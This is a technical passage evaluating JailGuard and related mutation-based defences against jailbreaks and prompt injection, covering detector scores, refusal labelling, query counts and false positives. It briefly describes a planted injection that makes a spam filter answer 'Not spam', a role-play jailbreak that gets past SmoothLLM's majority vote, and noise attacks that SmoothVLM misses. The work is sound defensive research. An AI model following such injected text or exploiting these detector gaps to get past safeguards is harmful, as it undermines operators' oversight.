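Zhang and colleagues ran an ablation to measure how much the divergence score contributes to JailGuard. They kept JailGuard's text variants but replaced the score with a SmoothLLM-style majority vote on refusal phrases. They also tried checking one randomly chosen answer for a refusal phrase.

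The ablation doesn't include FPRs, but converting precision and recall as before gives 4.8% for the vote (290 of the 6,000 harmless prompts) and 13.8% for divergence. The table also includes results for SmoothLLM's own ways of altering text.

| How the variants differ | Score | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JailGuard's default mixture | Divergence | 86.14% | 80.58% | 86.10% | 13.8% |
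| JailGuard's default mixture | Majority vote | 73.82% | 85.22% | 41.80% | 4.8% |
| JailGuard's default mixture | One random answer | 72.64% | 82.05% | 40.45% | 5.9% |
| Inserted characters | Divergence | 79.61% | 70.88% | 83.20% | 22.8% |
| Inserted characters | Majority vote | 73.89% | 83.28% | 43.45% | 5.8% |
| Swapped characters | Divergence | 72.32% | 61.15% | 84.48% | 35.8% |
| Swapped characters | Majority vote | 74.33% | 83.09% | 44.98% | 6.1% |

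With the default mixture, divergence catches 1,772 more attacks than the vote and flags 540 more harmless prompts. If 1% of 10,000 inputs were attacks, the vote would catch about 42 of the 100 attacks and flag about 480 harmless inputs. Divergence would catch 86 and flag about 1,370.

The vote's FPR hardly depends on how the detector alters the text, whereas divergence flags more than a third of harmless prompts when the detector swaps characters. Damaged text often changes what the model writes about a harmless question, but it seldom makes the model refuse. With swapped characters, the vote is even slightly more accurate overall. (For the two character-level methods, the vote's figures are its best results from four to eight copies, so the comparison slightly favours it.)

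Much of the vote's low recall comes from the prompt injections that make up half of the attacks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, a system asks the model whether a message about a lottery prize is spam, but text planted in the message diverts the model to a different passage, so it answers "Not spam". If a mutation breaks the attack, the model returns to its assigned task and correctly reports spam. The refusal score stays at zero even though the answer has changed, because neither answer is a refusal.

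Majority voting also misses jailbreaks that still work after most mutations. Zhang and colleagues describe a role-play attack for which SmoothLLM made eight mutated copies and the model refused only one. Because the model complied with the other seven, SmoothLLM let the attack through.

That example points to a limit of the ablation, which changes two things at once. It replaces embeddings with refusal labels, and it replaces a rule that one odd answer can trigger with a rule that requires half the answers to be refusals. The ablation does not test flagging at one refusal, which would have caught the role-play attack. The majority vote does only slightly better than checking a single answer, so it loses most of the benefit of sending eight variants. Flagging at one or two refusals might recover some of that benefit, but with more false positives.

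Zhang and colleagues ran the ablation only on text. Refusal labels work the same way for image inputs, since the answers are still text, but they may miss more attacks. If blurring makes the lettering in a typographic attack unreadable, the attack fails, but the model may describe a blurry picture instead of refusing.

### Recognising a refusal

All these results depend on labelling refusals correctly. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) lists three common ways to label them: searching for phrases, using a classifier trained on refusals, and asking a general-purpose language model to judge.

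A phrase search takes almost no compute, but its accuracy depends on the phrases chosen. *SLDR* (2026) lists six, including "sorry", "cannot", "it is not" and "it's important to", and counts any answer containing one of them as a refusal. Many helpful answers contain at least one of these phrases. *sudoLLM* (2025) abandoned phrase matching for this reason, giving the example of a medical answer that opened with sympathy for the user's discomfort and then gave advice.

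Three studies compared phrase lists with models, using human labels as the standard. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026) used 200 answers from 32 models, and *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) used answers to 50 harmful instructions. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) used answers to the 450 prompts of XSTest, a benchmark for unnecessary refusals. The last row of the table covers only answers on which the human annotators agreed.

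| Study | Phrase list | Trained classifier | General-purpose judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Blind Spot in Alignment* | 77.5% | 90.0% (SORRY-Bench judge) | 94.0% (GPT-4o) |
| *Beyond a Single Direction* | 68% | 86% (Llama Guard) | – |
| *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* | 90.0% | 96.3% (WildGuard) | – |

In the first two studies, most of the phrase lists' errors were missed refusals. The list in *Beyond a Single Direction* flagged no compliant answers as refusals but matched only 36% of actual refusals. The list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* had 93.0% precision and 56.4% recall, which works out to matching 53 of 94 refusals and wrongly flagging 4 of 106 other answers.

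Those error rates affect each flagging rule differently. Suppose that the model refuses all eight variants and each refusal has a 56.4% chance of matching the list, independently of the others. At least four refusals would match the list 77% of the time, so a majority vote would usually still work. All eight would match only 1% of the time, so JailGuard's extra rule would almost never apply. In practice a model tends to repeat its wording, so the list may match all eight refusals or none, and the extra rule would apply more than 1% of the time.

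False refusal labels matter most if one refusal is enough to flag an input. At the rate of 4 in 106, and again assuming independent errors, that rule would flag about 26% of inputs that received no refusals. The 200 answers responded to requests to design toxins, so an operator would need to measure the rate on ordinary traffic.

Trained classifiers are more accurate in these tests, but some were trained for a different task. Llama Guard, for example, classifies whether content is safe rather than whether the model refused. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 usually reported fewer unnecessary refusals than phrase matching on fine-tuned models, and used phrase matching on XSTest instead. Phrase lists work best when a model refuses in standard wording, so an operator with a single model could write a list from that model's refusals.

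An answer can also be neither a refusal nor harmful. When SmoothLLM changed many characters, models often replied that the question was a jumble of unrelated words. *SmoothLLM* notes that several automatic judges count this reply as a jailbreak. Hu and colleagues found a similar effect on Llama 2 defended by SmoothLLM, where 23.7% of attacks produced an answer without a refusal phrase, but GPT-4 judged only 1.9% of attacks to have succeeded. Many of the altered prompts had lost their harmful meaning, so the model answered them harmlessly.

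People, like classifiers, disagree about whether partial refusals count as refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, the annotators disagreed about answers that asked for clarification, or stated a limitation and then gave some help. WildGuard labelled these as refusals. When the study included such answers and used the majority label, WildGuard's agreement with the annotators fell from 96.3% to 89.5%.

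Written rules can at least make the labels consistent. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.7 written criteria for labeling answers as comply, refuse or ambiguous. A vague deflection with no useful content counts as a refusal, as does a safe redirection that stays on a harmful topic but leaves out the details someone could act on. A request for missing information in reply to a harmless but incomplete prompt counts as ambiguous.

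The rule on safe redirection suits a mutation-based detector because a fragile attack is expected to get usable instructions from some variants and general safety advice from others. The ambiguous label is also useful because a mutator can delete part of a harmless question, and the model may then ask for the missing part. Counting that reply as a refusal would penalise the user for an error the detector introduced.

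A judge adds a model call for each answer, and Rubenbauer and colleagues found that some judges refuse to process harmful material. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reduces the number of calls by running a small refusal classifier first and sending the judge, a language model, only the answers that the classifier does not mark as refusals. This catches refusals that the classifier misses, but it cannot correct an apology that the classifier wrongly marks as a refusal. It also saves few calls on harmless traffic, where most answers are not refusals and still go to the judge.

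Phrase lists also miss refusals in languages they don't cover. Gradient Cuff's list contains only English phrases such as "I apologize" and "I cannot", although one of the attacks in its tests translates requests into German, French, Swedish and Chinese. With this list, a refusal in German is scored as compliance. JailGuard's translation mutator returns the text to its original language, so a German prompt will usually get German answers, and with an English list the unanimous-refusal rule would not trigger for that user. An operator who serves several languages needs either a tested list for each one or a classifier or judge whose error rate has been measured in all of them.

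## How many mutated queries to send

The operator has to choose N, the number of variants, whichever score the detector uses. A larger N gives an attack more chances to fail visibly, but it also requires more inference and gives a harmless question more chances to get an unusual answer.

### JailGuard's results from 2 to 32 variants

Zhang and colleagues varied the number of mutated queries per input from 2 to 32 on a random sample of 1,000 text inputs and 200 image inputs. They used a sample because 32 variants of every input in the dataset would have used billions of paid tokens. With the default mixture of mutators, recall rose from 66.25% to 100% on text and from 60% to 100% on images.

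For most mutators, accuracy peaked between N = 6 and N = 14, then fell because the detector flagged more harmless inputs. Synonym replacement and machine translation change a prompt heavily, and a larger N could reduce accuracy with these mutators. In some cases it fell below 76.90%, SmoothLLM's best accuracy at any N in the same test.

Zhang and colleagues recommend eight variants by default and four to six when resources are limited. They report that accuracy drops only slightly from eight variants to four.

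This test recorded accuracy and recall but not the FPR. Once recall reaches 100%, every remaining error is a false positive. If 60% of the sample was harmless, as in the full dataset, an accuracy of 80% at N = 32 would mean an FPR of 33%.

The image sample is large enough to show that a detector using two variants misses many image attacks, but too small to choose between six and fourteen. At the dataset's usual mix, 200 images contain about 80 attacks and 120 harmless inputs. A measured accuracy of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points, and an FPR of 20% has a margin of about 7 points. Using the same images at every N makes the comparisons somewhat more precise, but a two-point difference in accuracy is still only four images. Even a recall of 100% on 80 attacks is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 4%.

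### The chance of at least one odd answer

A simple model reproduces the rise and fall in accuracy. Suppose that one odd answer is enough to flag an input, and that each variant gets an odd answer with probability q, independently of the others. All N answers are ordinary with probability (1 − q)^N, so

P(flag) = 1 − (1 − q)^N.

The table uses q = 0.02 for a harmless input and q = 0.25 for an attack. The last two columns show the resulting accuracy for two mixes of traffic.

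| N | Harmless inputs flagged | Attacks flagged | Accuracy, 40% attacks | Accuracy, 1% attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0% | 43.8% | 75.1% | 95.5% |
| 4 | 7.8% | 68.4% | 82.7% | 92.0% |
| 8 | 14.9% | 90.0% | 87.0% | 85.1% |
| 16 | 27.6% | 99.0% | 83.0% | 72.6% |
| 32 | 47.6% | >99.9% | 71.4% | 52.9% |

Later variants catch far fewer additional attacks than early ones but add almost as many false positives. Adding an eighth variant raises the share of attacks flagged by 3.3 percentage points and the share of harmless inputs flagged by 1.7 points. Adding a sixteenth raises these shares by only 0.3 and 1.5 points, respectively.

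In this model, accuracy peaks at N = 8 when 40% of inputs are attacks, as in JailGuard's dataset, but falls from the smallest N onward when only 1% are. At 1%, going from four variants to eight would catch about 22 more attacks per 10,000 inputs and flag about 710 more harmless inputs. The peak that Zhang and colleagues found therefore reflects the share of attacks in their test set, so an operator should choose N by comparing recall and FPR rather than by accuracy.

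The model assumes that the answers are independent and that every attack has the same q. JailGuard's results do not fit those assumptions well. Its text recall of 86.1% at N = 8 implies q ≈ 0.22. With that q, recall at N = 2 would be 39%, but the measured recall was 66.25%. For images, the same calculation gives 41%, but the measured recall was 60%.

One likely reason is that some attacks fail after almost any change, so two variants are enough to catch them, while others survive nearly every change. If half of all attacks had q = 0.05 and half had q = 0.45, the average would still be 0.25, but eight variants would catch only 66% of attacks, compared with 90% if every attack had q = 0.25.

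The chance of an odd answer, q, also varies among harmless inputs. Suppose that one in five has q = 0.10 and the others never get an odd answer. The average q is still 0.02, but the FPR is 11% at N = 8 and 19% at N = 32, compared with 48% in the table for N = 32. Operators should therefore measure the FPR at the N they plan to use, because an estimate extrapolated from another N could be badly wrong.

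The formula also predicts diminishing returns, since each extra variant adds 1 − q times as much as the one before. Luo and Gowda (2026) found this pattern in *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* when they sampled one to five answers to the same unaltered prompt and counted a jailbreak if any answer was harmful. Most of the increase in jailbreaks counted came by about the third answer.

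Their result only weakly supports using just three variants in a detector. It measures how often a model produces something harmful, not how well differences between answers separate attacks from harmless inputs. It is also based on few successes. With three answers per prompt, they recorded 16 for distilgpt2, a small older model, and four for Gemma. They also tested an inconsistency-based detector, a simplified form of Sleem and colleagues' method. It had higher recall than a word-based classifier but produced many false positives.

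### Why the threshold has to change with N

JailGuard's KL score depends on N even when the answers differ by the same amount. Suppose one answer has a similarity of 0.70 to the others, which have a similarity of 0.98 to one another. The table shows the largest KL value and how similar the odd answer must be to the rest for the input to pass at θ = 0.02.

| N | Largest KL value | Verdict at θ = 0.02 | Similarity needed to pass |
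|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.063 | Flag | Above 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.049 | Flag | Above 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.029 | Flag | Above 0.74 |
| 16 | 0.016 | Pass | Above 0.67 |
| 32 | 0.008 | Pass | Above 0.59 |

When one answer differs from the rest, JailGuard's score falls as the number of variants (N) grows, because JailGuard compares similarity profiles that each add up to 1. The odd answer's profile differs from the others mainly in one entry, its similarity to itself, and that entry is a smaller part of the total when there are more answers. At larger N, doubling N roughly halves the score.

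To keep the cutoff at a similarity of about 0.74, an operator would need θ ≈ 0.034 for four variants, 0.020 for eight and 0.011 for sixteen. These values apply only to this pattern of answers, so the operator should choose θ again from real answers whenever N changes.

Zhang and colleagues do not say whether they re-tuned θ when they varied N. If they kept θ fixed, changing N also changed how strict the rule was. A smaller difference would then be enough to flag an input at N = 2, which may help explain why recall was higher than the simple model predicts. The rule for unanimous refusals also applies more often at N = 2. If a model refuses each variant of an attack half the time, it refuses both variants 25% of the time at N = 2, but all eight only 0.4% of the time at N = 8.

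With θ fixed, a larger N also raises the number of odd answers the detector needs to flag a query. If the odd answers are similar to one another and have a similarity of 0.70 to the rest, the detector needs one at N = 8, two at N = 16 and three at N = 32. The score hardly changes when the share of odd answers stays the same. With a quarter of the answers odd, it is 0.049 at N = 4, 0.047 at N = 8 and 0.046 at N = 16.

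If harmless inputs produced only mildly odd answers of this kind, with q = 0.02, a fixed θ would give an FPR of about 4% at N = 16 and 3% at N = 32, so accuracy would improve with more variants. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy fall, which suggests that harmless inputs often get answers that differ more than this, or differ more often. The longer replies to their Antarctica question that appeared as N increased scored 0.11.

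### Largest difference, mean difference or majority

JailGuard flags an input when the largest difference between any two answers exceeds a threshold. A detector could instead use the average difference over all pairs, or flag an input only when at least half the answers are odd. The table shows the results of these rules on three sets of eight answers, where the difference between two answers is 1 minus their cosine similarity.

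| Pattern among eight answers | Largest difference | Mean difference | Answers outside the largest group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven at 0.98 to one another, one at 0.70 to the rest | 0.30 | 0.09 | 1 of 8 |
| Two groups of four, 0.98 within and 0.70 across | 0.30 | 0.18 | 4 of 8 |
| All eight at 0.80 to one another | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7 of 8 |

The largest difference is the most sensitive to a sturdy attack that fails on only one variant. With a fixed set of answers, adding another can raise this value but never lower it, so recall and FPR both rise with N. (JailGuard's rescaled KL score can fall, as the previous table shows.)

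The mean difference estimates how far apart two randomly chosen answers are. Extra variants make the estimate steadier without changing its average, so the same threshold remains reasonable at any N. But a single odd answer affects only 2/N of the pairs, so in the example the mean falls from 0.16 with four answers to 0.09 with eight and 0.06 with sixteen. The mean is also higher for eight evenly scattered answers, which a harmless open-ended question might produce, than for the set with one outlier. It therefore suits fragile attacks that split the answers into sizeable groups.

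A majority rule such as SmoothLLM's behaves differently again. If each variant of an attack fails with probability q, the chance that at least half fail is

P(block) = Σ C(N, t) q^t (1 − q)^(N−t), summed from t = ⌈N/2⌉ to N.

C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t variants out of N. For an attack with q = 0.25, the chance of blocking it falls from 26% at N = 4 to 11% at N = 8 and 3% at N = 16. For an attack with q = 0.60, the chance rises from 82% to 83% and then 86%. Extra variants bring the observed share of failures closer to q, so they help a majority vote only when most variants fail.

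Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing*, give a condition that guarantees a block with probability at least 1 − ε:

q ≥ 1/2 + √( ln(1/ε) / (2N) ).

A sufficient condition for blocking an attack 95% of the time is that q is at least 93% with eight variants, or 72% with 32. This is stricter than necessary, since the exact formula gives a minimum of about 71% with eight. With two variants, the condition would require q above 100%, so it guarantees nothing, although two variants can work well in practice.

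*SmoothLLM* reports that sending just two copies of a query, each with 10% of its characters changed, cut the success rate of GCG suffixes from 98.0% to between 13.9% and 39.8% on Vicuna, and from 52.0% to between 2.8% and 11.0% on Llama 2. The results varied with how the text was changed. With two copies, the majority vote lets a jailbreak through only if both copies succeed, which makes it effectively the same as a rule that flags one odd answer.

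Adding a third copy can weaken the vote, because a block then requires two failures instead of one. If an attack fails on each copy half the time, the chance of blocking it drops from 75% with two copies to 50% with three.

Lin and colleagues' own defence alters each copy of the query, repairs it by paraphrasing or similar rewriting, and then takes a majority vote. They compared two copies with ten against GCG suffixes that succeeded 49.4% of the time without defence. The success rate across six ways of altering the text was 0.5–1.0% with two copies and 0–0.8% with ten. They found that the amount of text altered affected attack success more than the number of copies did.

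These results show that a few queries can be enough against fragile suffixes, but two variants may not be enough against attacks written in ordinary prose, which survive more changes. The comparison of two copies with ten leaves out false positives, which stronger alterations may cause by changing the answers to harmless questions.

There is some similar evidence for images. In *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied adversarial patches, which change only a small area of an image. Their defence, SmoothVLM, randomly blacks out pixels in each copy of the image and takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded.

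Sending more masked copies of an image generally lowered the attack success rate in tests on 300 successful attacks, which used two to ten copies and masked 5–20% of the pixels. With ten copies, the rate was below 5%. The difference between two and ten copies was especially clear at 5% masking, where a single masked copy often failed to stop the attack.

An operator can't use the SmoothVLM results to choose the number of mutated queries (N) for JailGuard, because Sun and colleagues judged success by comparing each answer with the attacker's known target, which a deployed detector does not have. They also say that SmoothVLM remains vulnerable to attacks that spread small changes across the whole image, like the noise attacks in JailGuard's dataset.

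### Stopping early

A detector need not send all N variants at once. If it sends them one at a time and can label each answer as ordinary or odd, it can flag the input at the first odd answer and skip the remaining queries. The expected number of queries is then

E = ( 1 − (1 − q)^N ) / q.

Suppose the detector sends up to N = 8 variants and stops at the first odd answer, and each variant has probability q of producing one. It then sends an average of 3.6 variants for an attack with q = 0.25 and 7.5 for a harmless input with q = 0.02. If 1% of inputs are attacks, the overall average is 7.4, only 7% fewer than always sending eight. The reduction is small because most harmless inputs never produce an odd answer, so the detector still sends all eight variants.

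Stopping in this way never changes the verdict of a detector that uses refusal labels and flags at one refusal, but it can change JailGuard's. In the earlier example, the odd answer gives a KL value of 0.049 if it is among the first four answers, but only 0.016 after all sixteen. With θ = 0.02, a detector that checked after four answers would flag an input that it would pass after sixteen. Each extra check also gives a harmless input another chance to cross the threshold by accident.

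To save queries on harmless traffic, a detector needs a rule that can pass inputs early as well as flag them, such as the sequential probability ratio test. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) credits Abraham Wald with introducing the test in 1945 and showing that it is optimal for choosing between two simple hypotheses.

Here the hypotheses are that the input is harmless, with a probability q₀ of an odd answer, or an attack, with a higher probability q₁. After k odd answers and m ordinary ones, the likelihood ratio is

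Λ = (q₁/q₀)^k × ( (1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀) )^m.

The detector flags the input if Λ reaches (1 − β)/α, passes it if Λ falls to β/(1 − α), and otherwise sends another variant. α is the target false positive rate, and β is the target share of attacks missed.

With q₀ = 0.02, q₁ = 0.50, α = 1% and β = 10%, the detector flags an input if Λ reaches 90 and passes it if Λ falls to about 0.10. Λ starts at 1. Each odd answer multiplies it by 25, and each ordinary answer multiplies it by 0.51. Three ordinary answers in a row lower Λ to 0.13, which is still too high to pass, and a fourth lowers it to 0.07, so the input passes. One odd answer can't flag an input by itself because it raises Λ only to 25.

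The operator can cap the test at eight variants and flag any input whose ratio is above 1 at that point. In this example, an input with two or more odd answers would be flagged, so the detector can stop at the second odd answer. About 92% of harmless inputs pass after four queries, and harmless inputs take 4.3 queries on average.

The table compares this test with fixed rules, again assuming independent answers.

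| Rule | Average queries per harmless input | FPR | Recall, attacks with q = 0.50 | Recall, attacks with q = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four variants, flag at one odd answer | 4.0 | 7.8% | 93.8% | 68.4% |
| Eight variants, flag at one | 8.0 | 14.9% | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| Up to eight, stop and flag at the first | 7.5 | 14.9% | 99.6% | 90.0% |
| Eight variants, flag at two | 8.0 | 1.0% | 96.5% | 63.3% |
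| Sequential test, up to eight | 4.3 | 0.8% | 92.2% | 55.0% |

If 1% of 10,000 inputs are attacks with q = 0.50, the sequential test would send about 42,900 variants. Sending eight for every input would take 80,000, and stopping only at the first odd answer would take about 74,100. The sequential test sends slightly more variants than always sending four, and it catches nearly as many of these fragile attacks with about a tenth of the false positives.

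The test does worse on sturdier attacks, and no stopping rule can avoid this entirely. An attack with q = 0.25 gets four ordinary answers in a row 32% of the time, so any detector that passes an input after four ordinary answers misses at least 32% of such attacks. If the operator sets q₁ to 0.25 and keeps the same error targets, the test needs nine ordinary answers before it can pass an input. The number of queries the test can save therefore depends on the sturdiest attacks the operator wants to catch.

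Studies of other tasks report that early stopping greatly reduces the number of tokens or model calls. *ConSol* (Lee, Qi and colleagues, 2025) used a sequential test to find a model's most common answer to mathematics and science questions. This took 64–89% fewer tokens than sampling 40 answers every time, with broadly similar accuracy. *CGES* (Aghazadeh, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2025) used a Bayesian stopping rule to reduce the average number of calls from 16.0 to 6.7, while accuracy stayed within 0.4 percentage points.

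Stopping early saves fewer queries for a jailbreak detector that starts with eight than for a system that starts with more. A system that looks for the most common answer can also stop once most samples agree, whereas a jailbreak detector may need to find the one answer that differs.

The test's error rates also depend on how accurately q₀ and q₁ are estimated. An operator can estimate q₀ from harmless traffic, but q₁ varies between attacks and may be lower for new ones. If the true q₀ is 0.05 instead of 0.02, the FPR in the example rises from 0.8% to about 4.6%.

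*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a related method that limits false positives even if the detector checks after every answer and does not fix N in advance. The method raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio crosses 1/α, so a target FPR of 1% requires a ratio of 100. The guarantee is exact only if the ratio is correct, and an operator normally has to estimate it.

*E-valuator* (2025) tested such rules on a different problem, judging whether an AI agent's work was succeeding. One variant that relied on the exact guarantee exceeded its target false alarm rate on two of three datasets, probably because of errors in the estimated ratio. The paper's main method, which calibrates the alarm threshold on data, stayed within the target on all three.

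Sending variants one at a time also makes users wait longer than sending them in a batch. Lee and colleagues reduce the delay by sending several at once, typically two or three, before each check. In the worked example, sending variants in pairs would let about 92% of harmless inputs pass after two rounds.

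## Harmless questions whose answers vary

Answers to harmless inputs disagree for three main reasons: the question has many good answers, the model words the same answer in different ways, or the mutation changes the question's meaning. Each needs a different remedy, but a high divergence score does not show which one is the cause.

### Open-ended questions and changes of wording

Zhang and colleagues name requests with no clear answer as the main cause of JailGuard's false positives. Their example is a request for names for a friendly Telegram group. The model suggests different names each time, so the divergence between its answers is high whichever mutator the detector uses. Requests for stories, slogans or gift ideas probably have the same effect.

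Zhang and colleagues' error analysis suggests that such requests cause only some of the false positives. JailGuard misclassified 1,386 of the 10,000 text inputs, including 830 harmless ones. For 411 of the 1,386, none of the three mutators in the default mixture led to the right verdict even when used alone, and the analysis places the Telegram request in this group. If all 411 were harmless, they would still account for only about half of the false positives. For images, the group contains 18 inputs, compared with 124 false positives. The remaining errors may also include some open-ended requests, since scattered answers can stay below the threshold by chance with one of the mutators.

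The Antarctica question has one correct answer, but a few longer replies raised its divergence to 0.11. Either a mutation or ordinary randomness in the model could have produced them. Zhang and colleagues never compared the variants with repeated copies of the unaltered question, so their experiments do not show which it was.

### Mutations that change the question

Some text mutators damage meaning more than others. In Zhang and colleagues' demonstration, synonym replacement turns a "hypothetical story" into a "supposititious fib", and translation changes the name of a character, AIM, to "end". JailGuard passed 86.17% of harmless prompts with its default mixture, 79.27% with translation alone and 72.48% with synonym replacement alone. The table gives the false positive rate for every text mutator, calculated from the published precision and recall.

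| Text mutator | Harmless prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Punctuation insertion | 8.1% | 65.7% |
| Random insertion | 11.3% | 70.2% |
| Targeted insertion | 11.6% | 79.2% |
| Random deletion | 12.9% | 75.4% |
| Default mixture | 13.8% | 86.1% |
| Random replacement | 17.2% | 78.2% |
| Targeted replacement | 19.5% | 84.2% |
| Translation | 20.7% | 83.4% |
| Synonym replacement | 27.5% | 79.3% |

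Replacing characters with a mask marker flags more harmless prompts than inserting the marker, in both the random and targeted versions, probably because replacement overwrites six characters at a time while insertion leaves every original character in place. Synonym replacement is a poor choice on these figures, since translation catches more attacks with fewer false positives.

Image mutators can also remove the information a question depends on. Flipping a photographed page makes its text hard to read, converting an image to greyscale removes the answer to a question about colour, and a mask can cover the object the user asked about. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that flips and rotations can significantly affect an image's meaning, but their default mixture rotates 34% of variants by a random angle of up to 180 degrees. If all angles are equally likely, 77% of inputs get at least one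 variant turned by more than 90 degrees.

Jing and colleagues use a different standard for harmless changes when they train SelfGuard, their own detector. They treat random cropping and paraphrasing as harmless, but they label an image as mismatched with its question once a mask hides the relevant evidence. JailGuard's random mask is small, but it can still land on that evidence.

The published image results do not clearly show that more destructive mutators cause more false positives. Converted in the same way, the false positive rates range from 16.0% for greyscale to 22.8% for colour jitter, with vertical flipping and Gaussian blur both at 18.3%. With 600 harmless images, each rate has a margin of error of about three points, so most of the differences could be chance. One explanation is that MiniGPT-4's answers varied a good deal whatever the mutation. Another is that the flip and greyscale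 mutators leave some variants unchanged.

### How often newer models change their answers

Benchmarks on newer models show large differences between mutations. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine open image-and-text models on MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Vertical flipping lowered average accuracy by 10.3 percentage points, colour inversion by 10.1, horizontal flipping by 6.9 and greyscale by 3.2. How bad an image looked to a person was a poor predictor of the drop in accuracy. Mild glass blur lowered accuracy by 8.1 points, while a severe loss of brightness lowered it by only 1.6.

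A fall in accuracy understates how often answers change, because some wrong answers become right. Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Representations*, found that shifting images sideways turned 694 right answers wrong and 618 wrong answers right. Accuracy barely changed, but a detector that compares answers would have registered at least 1,312 disagreements.

Two more studies count changed answers directly. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, made 27 altered versions of each image using small shifts, crops, changes of scale, 30-degree rotations and overlaid text. Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, made 15 slightly lighter or darker versions of images from physics questions. The questions in all three studies had short or multiple-choice answers, so differences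 in wording contribute little to the counts.

| Study | Model | Change to the image | Single changes that altered the answer | Images whose answer changed at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Five open models | All 27 | 4–9% | 23–52% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | GPT-4o | Sideways shifts | 8% | 19% |
| Rosenfeld and colleagues | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Sideways shifts | 7% | 17% |
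| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | Rotation | 12.2% | 16.6% |
| Wani and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-2B | All types | 7.9% | 37.6% |
| Jung and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | Exposure | – | 9.6% |
| Jung and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | Exposure | – | 21.7% |
| Jung and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | Exposure | – | 47.6% |
| Jung and colleagues | Gemma-3-12B | Exposure | – | 62.4% |

These rates show that harmless changes to an image often alter a model's answer, even in 2026. They don't estimate JailGuard's FPR, because JailGuard uses different variants and a different score. The rows for all 27 changes and for all types include overlaid instructions on what to answer, which no sensibly designed detector would add. Jung and colleagues' physics questions are also harder than much ordinary traffic.

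Changed answers are concentrated in a minority of images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the open models in Rosenfeld and colleagues' study, 7% of single changes altered the answer. If every image were equally fragile, the answer would change at least once in 27 attempts for 86% of images, but it did so for only 36%. A user with a fragile question may therefore be blocked on every retry, while most users never notice the detector.

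Rotation changes answers about documents more often than answers about ordinary photographs. For the same model, 30-degree rotations changed 13% of answers about documents and 7% of answers on a general image benchmark. An operator whose users mostly upload forms or receipts should measure false positives on those images and consider leaving rotation out of the mutations.

### Why mixing mutators can raise divergence

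JailGuard compares the variants' answers with each other, not with the answer to the original input, so the answers can still agree if one mutation changes them all in the same way. Suppose translation makes a casual question more formal, and the model gives a longer reply as a result. Eight translated variants would all get long replies and a low divergence score, but a mixture of translated and untranslated variants would get both long and short replies, and a higher score.

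The default text mixture translates 24% of variants, so 89% of prompts get both translated and untranslated variants. If two of a prompt's eight replies came from translated variants and had a similarity of 0.70 to the rest, the prompt would score about 0.047, more than twice the text threshold.

If the detector avoided every error that at least one mutator in the mixture would have avoided on its own, its accuracy would rise to 95.89% on text and 98.20% on images. Zhang and colleagues call these figures the mixture's upper bounds. To reach them, the detector would have to use the right mutator for each input, which is impossible to choose without already knowing whether the input is an attack.

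The bounds are also high partly because an input counts as correct if the mixture or any of its three mutators classifies it correctly. With four independent random guesses, each with a 50% chance of being right, at least one would be correct 93.75% of the time.

It is better to compare each mixture's FPR with the average FPR of the three mutators, weighted by how often the mixture uses each. That average is 12.9% for text and 18.2% for images, compared with 13.8% and 20.7% for the mixtures, so mixing added about one percentage point of false positives on text and 2.5 on images. Recall was 9 points higher on text and 12 on images than the mutators' average recall, weighted the same way, so the mixture was probably worth using on this dataset.

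### Variation without any mutation

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. If the model gives token i a raw score z_i, it chooses that token with probability

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T),

where T is the temperature. Suppose only two tokens are plausible and their scores differ by 1. The model picks the lower-scoring one 27% of the time at T = 1, 12% at T = 0.5 and 0.7% at T = 0.2. At T = 0, the model always takes the highest-scoring token, so the same query should in theory always get the same answer.

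In practice it often doesn't. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order in which a server adds numbers changes between identical queries. The server processes queries from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change this order. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user cannot see or control. Fixing the random seed does not prevent this, as *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out, because the seed affects only the random choice of tokens.

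Thinking Machines Lab measured the effect by sending the same request 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a large open model. The lab got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. It got the same answer every time when it used software that adds numbers in the same order at every batch size, but one test task then took 42 seconds instead of 26.

The figure of 80 does not give the chance that eight answers would disagree, since a few of those 80 may account for most of the 1,000. A difference in wording late in an answer also may not change the meaning or move an averaged embedding very far. Rounding differences can have a more serious effect in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that small rounding differences in early tokens can lead these models to different chains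 of reasoning and affect their accuracy.

Small changes to an image can also change a model's answer. Jung and colleagues compared the model's token choices for original and altered images. The two most likely tokens had probabilities within 0.3 of each other in 93.0% of cases where the choices differed, and in 11.7% of cases where they agreed. In one example, a slight change in exposure made the model write "another task" instead of "a new task", and it then predicted a different robot action.

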